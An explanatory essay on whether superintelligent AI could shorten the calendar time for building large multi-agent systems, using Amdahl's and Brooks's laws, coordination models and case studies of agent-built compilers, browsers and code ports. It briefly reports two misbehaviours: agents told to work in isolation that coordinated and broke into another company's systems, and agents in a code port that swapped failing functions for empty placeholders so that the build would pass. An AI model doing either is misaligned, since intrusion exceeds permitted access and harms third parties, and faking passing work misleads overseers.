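# Could superintelligent AI shorten the time needed to build large coordinated AI systems?

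## The claim and what it assumes

A large coordinated AI system consists of many AI agents that divide up a job, exchange results and produce a joint outcome, together with the software and computers that run them. An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff at the leading AI companies already hand core research tasks to teams of agents. Superintelligence means an AI system, or a collective of them, that far exceeds the best human experts at almost all intellectual work. Some forecasters argue that it would design, test and deploy very large coordinated systems in weeks or months, where human engineers would need years.

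A bank might use a large coordinated AI system to replace its forty-year-old payment software. A lead agent reads the old program, splits the job into a thousand pieces and gives each piece to a separate agent, with a note on how it must work with the neighbouring pieces. The agents record their notes and decisions in a shared memory, so the agent working on refunds can find out that another agent changed the date format an hour ago. Checkers, some of them agents and others ordinary test programs, test each finished piece and send the faulty ones back. Each model runs inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory, instructions and links to other agents. The whole system runs in a data centre, which supplies the chips, network and power.

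A thousand agents is a realistic number in 2026. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which roughly 1,200 agents inside OpenAI, each told to complete security tests in isolation, coordinated over a makeshift message board and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Agents can therefore coordinate at that scale even when nobody wants them to. Getting them to coordinate reliably on the job their owners chose is an engineering problem that takes time to solve. Engineering time is the calendar time from the decision to build a system until it works in use. It differs from hours of labour, since a hundred people can put in a year's worth of hours in a week.

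The work falls under AI research and development (AI R&D). *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, defines this as scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems. It separates the scientist's tasks (forming hypotheses, interpreting odd results, deciding who gets computing power) from the engineer's (writing the code for an experiment, checking that it doesn't crash, fixing bugs). It also describes the surrounding functions that keep any organisation going, such as raising money, hiring, and buying or renting computers.

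Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) offers a finer breakdown, modelled on O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of about 1,000 occupations and their tasks. It has six phases, which Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* lists as decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. Each phase has an input and an output. "Run", for example, starts with a finished benchmark and its supporting software and ends with a set of results. It covers watching training runs and rescuing them when they go wrong, keeping large clusters of chips working, and keeping models available to users. The phases are divided into more than sixty tasks, which Epoch AI rates from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement.

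The list describes how people do this work, which is a weakness because AI might do it differently. Some tasks might become unnecessary before anyone automates them. Epoch AI's own example is the memo that summarises key takeaways, which agents with other ways of communicating may never need to write.

### From one machine to a collective

The oldest version of the claim concerns a single machine. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" (quoted in Toner and colleagues).

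That passage is about designing a better machine. It omits manufacturing it, training it and testing it on real work, which take up much of the time in an actual project.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom extended the idea to groups in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Alongside a mind that thinks faster than a human and one that thinks better, he described a "collective superintelligence", a large number of lesser intellects organised so that together they far outperform any existing cognitive system. He expected it to do best on problems that split into parts which the members can solve in parallel and check separately. The bank's payment software is fairly close to that kind of problem, unlike one in which every part depends on every other part.

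*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), treats a coordinated AI collective as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. The other three are more computing power and data, a new kind of algorithm, and AI that improves AI. To count as superintelligent in the report, a system should reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and it should do so in a tenth of the time or less.

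That definition partly answers the question, because it excludes any system without a large speed advantage. But a tenfold speedup would still leave a ten-year project taking a year. Finishing a two-year project in two weeks would require a speedup of about fifty times, so the forecasters' timeline of "weeks" assumes much more than the definition's minimum.

Genewein and colleagues take collectives seriously mostly because of how AI systems can be copied and how they can communicate. An operator can copy an AI system exactly, including everything it has learned on the job, and can start or stop copies as the work requires. Agents can also exchange information faster than any human organisation can. An AI chief executive could communicate directly with every employee, which would remove much of the need for layers of managers. Other collectives might work more like a market, using prices and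 auctions to assign work. If single models stopped improving at roughly human level, a group of millions might still become superhuman through its size alone.

They are much less sure how well such groups would work. They say today's collectives often gain from working in parallel but seldom from real specialisation, since the "specialists" tend to be one general model with different instructions. They leave open whether a group of near-identical models can be smarter than its members, and on which tasks.

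Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, an essay in the journal *Science*, go further and reject the idea of a single giant mind. They expect a growing society of humans and agents. They describe an agent that faces a hard problem by copying itself, giving each copy a different subtask and recombining the results. A copy that gets stuck can do the same. Their main evidence comes from inside single models. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, produce something like a debate between distinct perspectives while reasoning, and the researchers' experiments in which they strengthened that debate indicate that it accounts for the models' better accuracy on hard tasks. This evidence is suggestive, but a debate within one model's reasoning is very different from coordination among a thousand separate agents, which also have to agree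 on details such as data formats.

Evans and colleagues also want developers to put as much effort into "agent institutions" as into the agents. These institutions would have fixed roles and rules, as in a courtroom, where the roles of judge, attorney and jury stay the same whoever fills them. They insist that humans remain inside these institutions. They don't estimate how long any of this would take to build. If they are right, a large coordinated system has more parts than the agents and the data centre, and some of its steps will move only as fast as people do.

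### The chain of assumptions

The modern claim combines these ideas. It assumes that AI does each task faster than people do, that many copies work at once, and that AI itself designs the team and its rules. It also assumes that simulation replaces slow trials and that computers and deployment keep up with the designs. Each finished system would then help build the next one.

A model can finish a single task sooner than a person by reading and writing faster and by finding a better plan, and the two gains multiply. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay from the GPT-4 era, gives the example of a programmer whose plan has twice as many steps and who needs twice as long for each step, and who therefore takes four times as long overall. Large projects have many layers of planning, so a modest advantage at every layer could compound into a big one. The same essay doubts that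 a million Einsteins would be a million times as useful as one, since they would spend much of their time on routine work or waiting for experimental results.

The case for many copies depends on how quickly an operator can add them. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up Moore's law, the exponential improvement of computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years. Increasing the number of AI researchers about twentyfold might take hours if a company moves computers over from other work, or weeks if it has to install new ones. Chan and colleagues calculate that one leading developer's computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, while such companies employ thousands. They assume that the systems match experts at AI R&D and cost about as much to run as today's.

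Before copies of an AI can work as a team, somebody has to decide how large the groups should be, who checks whom and what happens when two agents disagree. Social scientists have studied these questions in human groups for a century, but as Evans and colleagues point out, almost none of that research has reached work on AI reasoning. The claim therefore assumes that AI can design its own organisation, a subject on which human engineers don't have much to teach it.

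Simulation matters because trials are slow. Where good simulators exist, more computing power gives agents more experience, and they can rehearse a job thousands of times before doing it for real. Genewein and colleagues list cases where this doesn't work: chemical reactions run at their own rate, heavy objects take time to move, and no simulator can predict new organisms or the weather precisely over long periods. The bank's software can be partly simulated. Its engineers can replay old payments as often as they like, but this can't show them what customers will do with a product that doesn't exist yet.

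A better program can start running almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction, so Chan and colleagues focus on advances in software alone. Developers must still decide how to divide a fixed stock of chips between inference compute, which runs trained models, including agents that do research, and experimental compute, which is used to test research ideas. When both use the same chips, running an extra thousand agents to produce ideas leaves less capacity for testing them. Deployment adds further delays because a finished system still has to pass safety checks and gain the acceptance of the people who will use it.

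The last assumption is that the gains from each round help produce the next. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems contributing to the development of more capable AI systems, in the limit without human help. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026) reserves the term for that limit and describes the present as short of it, with agents writing code, running experiments and in some projects testing their own ideas, while people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. Researchers call skill at that kind of judgement "research taste". Whether progress would keep speeding up with human labour and computing power held fixed is a separate question, which depends on how fast new ideas get harder to find.

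The claim can still partly hold if one of its assumptions fails. If simulation turns out to be a poor substitute for trials, agents still write code quickly, but the trials take as long as they did before. The effect on the schedule then depends on whether the slow steps lie on the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must happen one after another, which sets the project's shortest possible duration. The feedback loop matters less for engineering time than its fame suggests, because a company could build one system much faster than before without an intelligence explosion. It needs the loop only if each project is to go faster than the last.

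Experts disagree about how many of these assumptions will hold. Participants in a July 2025 workshop, described by Toner and colleagues, did not agree on whether AI progress was more likely to accelerate or level off. Chan and colleagues, writing in September 2026 with much more automation to study, think the preliminary evidence suggests that years of advances could happen in months or less. Some forecasts, including the *AI 2027* scenario and those of the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, put dates on versions of the claim.

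### Four kinds of speed

Much of the disagreement comes from mixing up four different quantities, all of which people report as "AI makes us X times faster".

Speed on a single task is the easiest to observe. A machine learning researcher told the same workshop that, on well-chosen tasks, AI models did in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. Nobody's whole job consists of such tasks, so his experience doesn't show that a whole job would speed up as much.

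Labour uplift is the amount of research or engineering work people get done in a given time with AI, divided by the amount they would get done without it. Suppose an engineer spends 10 hours of a 40-hour week on debugging, and an agent makes the debugging five times faster. Debugging now takes 2 hours and the other work still takes 30, so the same work takes 32 hours instead of 40. The fivefold speedup in debugging therefore gives an uplift of 40/32, or 1.25.

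Progress acceleration is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than in a stated earlier period, so a figure can't be interpreted without knowing that period. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a threshold in the safety policy of the AI company Anthropic, which is met when capabilities advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an estimate by the research organisation METR that progress at Anthropic has also roughly doubled, but relative to March 2024 to October 2025, when AI was already some help.

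Progress acceleration is usually smaller than labour uplift because progress depends on computing power and data as well as research work, and AI assistance directly speeds up only the research work (Linch 2026, *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*). To double the overall rate of progress, AI has to far more than double the speed of research work. Linch compares this to Los Alamos, where physicists who thought twice as fast would not have halved the time to an atomic bomb.

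The claim about large coordinated systems concerns how much calendar time a project takes, which none of the other three quantities gives directly. A company can double its rate of progress by learning more from each training run, without making the runs any shorter. Training runs can currently take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues.

An invented example, with figures chosen for easy arithmetic, shows how the quantities differ. Suppose a company needs 12 months to build a large coordinated AI system, from the decision to go ahead until the system works in use. Design, coding and debugging take 8 of those months, and training runs, full-scale trials, decisions and approvals take the other 4. This split is a simplification, because in practice a failed trial leads to more design work. Of Epoch AI's phases, design and build fill most of the 8 months, run and decide fill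 most of the 4, and analysis and communication occur in both.

If AI makes the design, coding and debugging four times faster and nothing else changes, the 8 months become 2, the other 4 stay as they are, and the project takes 6 months. Engineers could accurately report that their work goes four times faster, even though the company's total wait is only halved. Faster tasks, more copies and better-designed teams would all mainly shorten the 8 months. Simulation, computing power and quicker deployment would have to shorten the other 4 months for the project to take only a few weeks.

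## Steps that must happen in order, and the limits of adding more workers

In the 12-month example, making the engineering four times faster only halved the wait. The rule behind this is Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 to work out how much a program gains from running on many processors. Suppose an improvement affects a share p of the original time and makes that share s times faster. The affected share now takes p/s and the rest still takes 1 − p, so the whole job speeds up by a factor of

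1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

In the example, p is 8/12, or two thirds. If AI makes the design, coding and debugging 20 times faster, the 8 months shrink to 0.4 and the other 4 don't change, so the project takes 4.4 months, which is 2.7 times faster. Even infinitely fast engineering would leave those 4 months, limiting the overall speedup to threefold. Most of the gain comes from the first fourfold speedup in engineering, which saves 6 months. Going from 4 to 20 times faster saves another 1.6 months, and any further speedup saves at most 12 days.

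Anyone who expects the project to take one month must therefore also expect training runs, trials and approvals to speed up. With the engineering down to 0.4 months, those steps would have to go nearly seven times faster to fit into the remaining 0.6 months.

### Whether the slow steps stay slow

An obvious objection is that the 4 months aren't fixed, since they depend on how the company works now, and AI can change that too. Suppose two month-long trials run one after the other only because the same engineers have to prepare both. With enough agents to prepare them together, the trials can run at the same time, which saves a month even though each trial takes as long as before. An agent might also draft answers to a safety reviewer's questions overnight.

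This is a fair objection to treating Amdahl's law as a forecast, but the law still shows which steps take up the remaining time. The slow steps took a third of the original project's time, and once engineering is 20 times faster, they take 91 percent of the shortened total.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that human review became a new bottleneck at the company after AI sped up coding. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic warns that lines of code almost certainly overstate the true gain. By May, its model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code. Employees working with AI also came up with far more ideas for projects and tools than the company could pursue.

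Anthropic now has an automated Claude reviewer read proposed code changes before they go in. In a retrospective test, the company found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Existing checks had missed all of those bugs, so catching a third would have been a real improvement. The test didn't measure how many of the bugs that people catch the reviewer would miss, which a company would need to know before removing people from the process. Anthropic suggests that organisations may get better at finding and clearing bottlenecks. That seems plausible, but its article doesn't include waiting times from before and after the change, so it is unclear how much of the delay the reviewer removed.

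*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) gives a reason to expect people to remain a slow step. Liang's model breaks a task into many small decisions. For a fraction of these, the "novel" ones, the agent can't guess what its owner wants, so a person has to specify it. People also spend time checking the output, correcting mistakes and dividing up the task, and Liang assumes that all this work grows in proportion to the size of the task. A better agent then reduces the human effort per decision, but a task twice as large still needs twice the effort. Human effort drops to a small fixed amount only when the agent can handle everything, and the model has no stage between proportional and fixed effort.

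Liang uses this to interpret a prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could compress a century of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. If nine tenths of the work is routine and the last tenth is a chain of insights that each depend on the one before, Amdahl's law limits the speedup to tenfold. That limit depends on the nine-to-one split, which is an assumption.

Most of the model's conclusions follow from its assumptions, as Liang acknowledges, so its value depends on when those assumptions hold. Automatic tests and formal proofs can take over much of the checking, and one high-level instruction can settle many small decisions. An agent that learned during a task would need fewer and fewer instructions. Liang considers this the most likely way for the model to fail, though in March 2026 he knew of no system that learned this way. The model does not cover an agent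 that sets its own goals. It therefore describes a company in 2026 better than it describes a superintelligent system that builds another AI system with little human direction.

The model also allows for large speedups from faster workers. A thousand agents can't shorten a chain of insights that must come in order, but a single system that thinks 100 times as fast as a human researcher could get through a year's worth of that researcher's insights in about four days. Much of the case for large agent teams, however, depends on having more workers rather than faster ones.

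### Brooks's law and workers that can be copied

Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Experienced staff have to stop working to train the newcomers, and somebody has to divide the work again. Everyone also has more colleagues to coordinate with. A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or 45 for ten people and 4,950 for a hundred.

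Copies of an AI model avoid some of this, because a new copy already has the skills of the original. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) expects the switch from human to machine researchers to cause a large one-time increase in how many can usefully work together.

A new copy of an AI still needs some onboarding, because it inherits what the model learned in training but has no information about the current state of the project. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini reports that each new agent spent significant time finding its way around the code, and that he told the agents to keep detailed notes for their successors. Giving each copy an existing agent's full working memory would solve this, but every copy would also inherit that agent's mistaken ideas about the project.

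Duplicated work is harder to avoid, because identical agents in identical situations tend to pick the same next step. Oyama, Sakurai and Kashima (2026) warn in *MACC* that large numbers of research agents that can't see each other's intermediate results will run the same experiments many times and waste computing power. They propose a shared record of everything the agents have tried, with rewards for agents that publish results and reproduce those of others. They haven't tested this proposal, but the problem it addresses occurs in nearly every large agent project.

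Copies also make the same mistakes. Suppose three reviewers each miss 20 percent of bugs. If their blind spots are unrelated, all three will miss less than 1 percent of bugs. If they are copies with the same blind spots, they will all miss the same 20 percent, and adding more copies won't help. Real models fall between these extremes. *The second half of harness design* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of more than 350 language models in which, on one dataset, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Errors were highly correlated even between models from different companies, so adding a reviewer from another company helps less than it would if their errors were unrelated.

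Liang finds another version of Brooks's law in companies where each person directs a group of agents. More productive people create more output for their colleagues to check and integrate, so each extra person takes up more of the rest of the team's time. In his worked example, making each person ten times as productive reduces the size of the fastest team from 100 people to 18 and cuts the project's calendar time only from 100 units to 55. He chose the parameter values for illustration, but the example shows how a tenfold gain for each worker can become less than a twofold gain for the project.

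### The ceiling on useful workers

Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, builds a general argument from these difficulties, starting with a difference between making goods and finding ideas. A company that doubles its workers, machines and materials can make at least twice as many chairs, since it can repeat the same process. But if two research teams do the same work, they find the same idea twice, and the second copy is almost worthless. Extra researchers therefore speed up research only if somebody can split it into different useful tasks, run them at the same time and combine the results.

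He calls the tools and methods for doing this "parallelization technology". Examples include software for running agent teams, and a simulator good enough to let a robot factory test many changes to its production line at once. At any moment, useful research effort is limited by either the number of researchers or the technology for using them together, whichever is scarcer. His robot factory example shows why the second limit exists. However many engineers join, the factory's productivity won't double in the next ten minutes, because people have to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times.

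Trammell shows that no company could have enough chips to run every possible AI experiment at once and keep the best result. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models. Light would need vastly longer than the age of the universe to cross a structure large enough to store them all.

Two things limit how much adding chips or workers can speed up realistic AI research. One is the serial depth of experiments. Some calculations in a training run need the results of earlier ones, so doubling the number of chips can double the number of runs without making any single run finish sooner. Faster chips and similar advances can shorten a run. The other limit is the coordination of thought. A million AI researchers are useful only if they can come up with a million distinct plans, learn from one another's results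 and divide themselves sensibly among the promising directions. Only a finite number can do this productively at any given time, and raising that number takes research that runs into the same limits.

Forecasts of an intelligence explosion mostly leave this out. In the standard model, better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers find still better algorithms. Whether the loop speeds up depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how strongly progress responds to extra research. Trammell adds a third quantity, the speed at which parallelization technology improves, and gets three possible outcomes:

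- If it improves at least as fast as the supply of research effort, the standard forecast stands.
- If it improves faster than technology in general but more slowly than the supply of research effort, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

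Trammell doesn't say which of these is most likely. He thinks that in the past a shortage of researchers usually held technology back more than a shortage of ways to use them, and that automation could reverse this by multiplying researchers very quickly. He also lists ways around this limit. Individual AI researchers could keep getting smarter, and unlike human staff, they presumably won't leave to start a competitor. Developers might also eventually make their agents more varied than any human team, which could help because, he remarks, a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. At present, though, the agents are much less varied than human teams.

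How long a single project takes depends more on how many agents can usefully work on it at once than on how fast that limit grows. If only 2,000 agents can usefully work on a large coordinated system at a time, a company with a million agents will finish it no sooner than a company with 2,000 equally good ones. The larger company could run 500 such projects at once, which would be very valuable, but each would take just as long.

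Trammell proposes an experiment to find the limit on useful group size. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model called NanoGPT train more efficiently, and measure how much progress each group makes in a fixed period. Fixing the period helps distinguish the losses caused by crowding from the effect of ideas getting harder to find over time. The researchers would look for the group size at which extra agents mostly repeat work or get in each other's way, then test how much improved coordination tools raise it.

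### Putting a number on coordination

An equation in Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, makes these losses explicit. It gives the time a group of n agents needs as a fraction of the time that one agent would need alone:

time = (1 − p) + p/(n × φ × ρ) + d

Here p is the share of the work that the agents can divide among themselves, and φ (phi) is the share of its time that an agent spends on the task itself rather than on communication. The useful share of the parallel work is ρ (rho), after subtracting duplication, interference and badly divided jobs, and d is any coordination delay during which nobody works. When φ and ρ equal 1 and d equals 0, the equation becomes Amdahl's law.

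Ten agents sharing a job that is 90 percent divisible would ideally finish in 0.1 + 0.9/10 = 0.19 of the time one agent needs, making them 5.3 times faster. If they spend 70 percent of their time on the task and 60 percent of that work is useful, they do the useful work of 10 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 4.2 agents. With an added delay of 0.05, the time becomes 0.1 + 0.9/4.2 + 0.05, or about 0.36, and the group is about 2.7 times faster.

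If one agent would need the full 8 months for the engineering in the 12-month example, this group of ten would need 2.9 months. The steps that the agents don't work on take another 4 months, so the whole project would take 6.9 months. Without coordination losses, it would take 5.5. The losses add about six weeks, much less than the 4 months for the other steps.

The equation also implies that if the delay d is as large as the divisible share p, no team of agents can finish sooner than a single agent.

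Larger groups tend to spend more time communicating, so φ usually falls as n rises. Suppose each link between two agents takes 2 percent of each agent's time. If everyone talks to everyone, an agent in a group of 51 has 50 links and no time left for work. In a reporting tree, where agents talk only to their superior and their subordinates, the average agent has fewer than two links however large the group gets, and loses less than 4 percent of its time. But an agent with 50 direct subordinates would also have no time left for work, so large groups need several layers of managers.

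Zarov and colleagues then measured real teams. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work as a small company, in which a chief executive agent could hire up to eight specialists and all the agents shared files and a message board. Coordination took 12 percent of working time with one specialist and 30 percent with eight. The 70 percent in the worked example is therefore realistic for a team of nine. The growth in coordination time fit a reporting tree quite well, but not a group in which everyone talks to everyone.

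With the same number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), these companies reached about the same average scores as a single agent thinking for longer, but in roughly a third of the time. On one set of long tasks, they trailed the single agent while hiring and planning, but teams of two or four specialists overtook it after about 0.4 hours. The researchers calculated these times from the longest chain of dependent work in each log, which excludes queues for computing power, so a real user could wait longer.

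Code output rose much more slowly than the number of specialists. Eight specialists wrote about 2.3 times as much code as one, according to the fitted curve. The figure was about 3.9 times on open-ended tasks and 1.9 times on tasks with a fixed specification, such as rewriting a software library. Lines of code are a crude measure, and leaving the chief executive out of the headcount makes the growth look slower than it was. Still, the difference between the two kinds of task supports Trammell's point that extra workers need different things to do.

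### Experiments with different numbers of agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest controlled comparison of single agents and teams. It covers 260 combinations of model, task and team structure on six benchmarks, including financial analysis, web research, software repair and a planning game based on Minecraft. The teams took four forms: agents working separately, agents under a coordinator, agents debating as equals, and a mixture of the last two. Every setup had about the same computing budget.

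Averaged over all the tasks, teams did about as well as single agents, but the results varied by task. On financial analysis, a team under a coordinator succeeded 63 percent of the time against 35 percent for a single agent, a relative gain of 81 percent. One agent could read company filings while others looked at the news and at operations. In the planning game, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39 to 70 percent. To build a wall in the game, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item. A team assigned the first steps to separate agents, even though the lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory. The team used up its budget on messages.

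Kim and colleagues found that teams stopped helping once a single agent could solve about 45 percent of the tasks. Most of the software repair tests were above that level, and all four team types did slightly worse on them than a single agent. If this pattern holds for later models, better agents would reduce the need for teams on tasks of a given difficulty, and builders would need harder or larger projects to make good use of many agents.

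The study also tested groups of up to nine agents. One older Google model did best with seven agents, and a stronger one improved little beyond five under a coordinator. The number of exchanges rose faster than the number of agents, from about 7 for a single agent to a projected 157 for a group of ten. With a fixed budget, this leaves each agent very little capacity for reasoning.

The fixed budget helps isolate the effect of team structure, but it makes the experiment a poor guide to engineering time. An average trial used 4,800 tokens, far fewer than a real software project would use. A company in a hurry would spend ten times as much to finish in half the time, which the experiment didn't allow. The models tested also date from 2025 or earlier.

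Later studies found a similar peak with other models. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested agents working in a chain on exam questions. In abstract algebra, two agents got 61 percent right, four got 73 percent and eight got 65 percent. The decline remained when the researchers held the amount of text constant, so they attribute it to coordination rather than to the models' trouble with long inputs. However, a building project can be divided among eight workers much more easily than an exam question can.

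In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) used a more relevant kind of task. They had between 1 and 32 agents build eight web applications, such as an online shop and a library system. Token use per agent was lowest at around eight agents, while total token use kept rising. This measure doesn't capture the quality of the application or the time it took, so eight isn't necessarily the best team size. They also designed a more structured team along lines that Brooks had suggested, with specialised roles and a coordinator that controls most communication. Routing everything through one agent means fewer messages but also creates a queue. The structured team matched other systems on quality and token use but took longer to finish.

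Better coordination can raise the number of agents at which performance peaks. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026), a paper from Meta, attributes poor scaling to three weaknesses in how designers connect agents. Each agent has more to read as the group grows, good findings get lost among poor ones, and a few failed agents can bring down the rest. The paper's system, ScaleMAS, coordinates agents through a shared medium. Its results improved up to eight agents on all four benchmarks and continued to scale up to 128. It also beat the alternatives while using less computing power.

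That is fairly close to the second half of Trammell's experiment, in which better coordination tools raise the number of useful agents. It also means that a peak at four or eight agents reflects a particular design. According to Zarov and colleagues, OpenAI has since run around 10,000 agents at once in the group that produced the final proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. We can't tell from that number how much sooner the group finished than 1,000 agents would have.

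### Many agents on one program

A project by Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, shows how the limits appear in practice. In early 2026, Carlini had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler from scratch. A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. The goal was to compile Linux, an operating system with a very large codebase. The agents had no manager and could not message each other. Each agent claimed a task by creating a text file, worked on its own copy of the code, and merged the result into a shared version.

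The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The agents produced a compiler of 100,000 lines that could build a working version of Linux for three kinds of processor. It passed 99 percent of the tests in most standard test suites. It also had serious shortcomings. It relied on GCC, an established compiler, for one step of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the programs it produced ran less efficiently than GCC's did with all optimisation switched off. Towards the end, new features and fixes often broke things that already worked.

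For most of the project the work was easy to divide, because hundreds of tests were failing and each agent could pick a different one. Then the agents started compiling Linux, which was one giant task. All 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, so the team was no better than a single agent. Carlini solved this by having GCC compile most of the files, chosen at random, while the new compiler handled the rest. If the result failed, the fault had to be in the files the new compiler had handled. This let the agents work on different bugs in different files.

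Carlini's agents could work in parallel because he had set up a comparison with GCC, and they eventually got the new compiler to handle every file. Finding pairs of files that worked separately but failed together took another method. But a person had to think of the comparison, and it relied on a finished compiler that already gave the right answers. A team building a new kind of system usually has no such reference. Carlini didn't run the project with one agent or with four, so we can't tell from the two weeks how much time the other 15 agents saved.

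The software company Cursor had hundreds of agents build a web browser. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin) describes a first version of the system in which all agents were equal and claimed tasks in a shared file that only one could edit at a time. Twenty agents slowed to the pace of two or three because most were waiting for the file. They also avoided hard problems and made small, safe changes. Cursor then separated planners, which divide up the project, from workers, which each finish one task without talking to the others. In nearly a week, this system wrote more than a million lines of code. The company's chief executive said the browser "kind of works" (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*).

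Cursor had a review problem similar to Anthropic's. One agent checked and merged all the work, and hundreds of workers were soon waiting for it. The engineers removed that role and stopped requiring every change to be free of errors, because a single typo could halt the whole system while dozens of agents tried to fix it. Lin reports in *Towards self-driving codebases* that the system then made about 1,000 changes an hour at its peak. Allowing errors left a small, steady number of them in the code, and Lin thinks such a system needs a clean-up pass before release. Some of the checking therefore moves to the end of the project, where it adds to the critical path again.

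When hundreds of agents were building a browser on one machine, much of the time went to compiling, because they were all rebuilding the same large program and overloading the disk. In a later run, the agents split the browser's code into many self-contained parts. This left the browser badly broken for a few days, but afterwards the agents spent far less time waiting, and the system worked several times faster.

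## What AI agents can already build and discover on their own

Carlini's compiler and Cursor's browser were new programs, and both still had obvious faults when their agents stopped work. Agents have produced better results when rewriting a working program in another language. These ports are about as tightly specified as large software projects get, so they give an idea of how fast AI engineering can go when there is little left to decide.

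### Rewriting a program that already works

In May 2026, Jarred Sumner had teams of Claude agents translate Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of code and more than 22 million downloads a month. As Sumner explains in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Zig programmers have to manage memory by hand, and mistakes kept causing crashes and leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many of those mistakes before the program runs. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of the company's Claude Fable 5.

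He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig's patterns, and Claude turned the conversation into a written guide. He then tried the process on 3 files before running it on all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two others reviewed it for faults, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers didn't see the first agent's reasoning and were instructed to assume that the code was wrong.

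At the peak, 64 agents worked at once. Two minutes into the first full attempt, they were undoing each other's work with version-control commands, which Sumner then banned. Later, when he asked them to get everything to compile, some replaced the troublesome functions with empty placeholders. He gave the reviewers a new rule to address this, and the behaviour stopped within a few hours.

The first full draft didn't run. After some reorganisation, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents divided among themselves. They then worked through Bun's test suite, which on Linux contains about 60,000 tests and well over a million checks. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. Eleven days after the start, the Rust version passed the whole suite on every platform, with no tests skipped or deleted, and Sumner merged it into the main codebase.

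The AI use would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, with no time for other work, so in practice he would never have started. Finishing in eleven days instead of a year is a speedup of about 33 times. But the year is one engineer's guess, and work continued after the code was merged. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, began using the new Bun on June 17, 45 days after the port began, and the new version had not yet been generally released when Sumner wrote his account in July. Measured to that first large-scale use, the speedup is about eightfold. This probably understates it, because a port by hand would also have needed some weeks of trials after the merge.

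Sumner set the goal and designed the process, while the tests and the reviewing agents did most of the checking. Nobody could read a million new lines closely, so he read many of them next to the original and otherwise checked that the reviewers were catching real discrepancies. The port still introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed, mostly where code looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one, the same line checked a value and updated a list. Zig always ran that line, but Rust left it out of release builds, so the list stopped updating for users but still updated in the developers' own version.

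In 2026, GitHub completed a port of similar size, moving the software that runs its Copilot coding agent from TypeScript into more than 800,000 lines of Rust (Toub, 2026, *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*). The port took about 14.5 weeks, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). Engineers replaced the old code in stages, through 128 sets of changes, with automated tests and human review, and GitHub kept releasing new versions throughout. Jovanović (2026) notes in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that headlines credited the port to one engineer and $120,000 worth of AI use. Toub writes that a rewrite of this size "wasn't affordable before agents".

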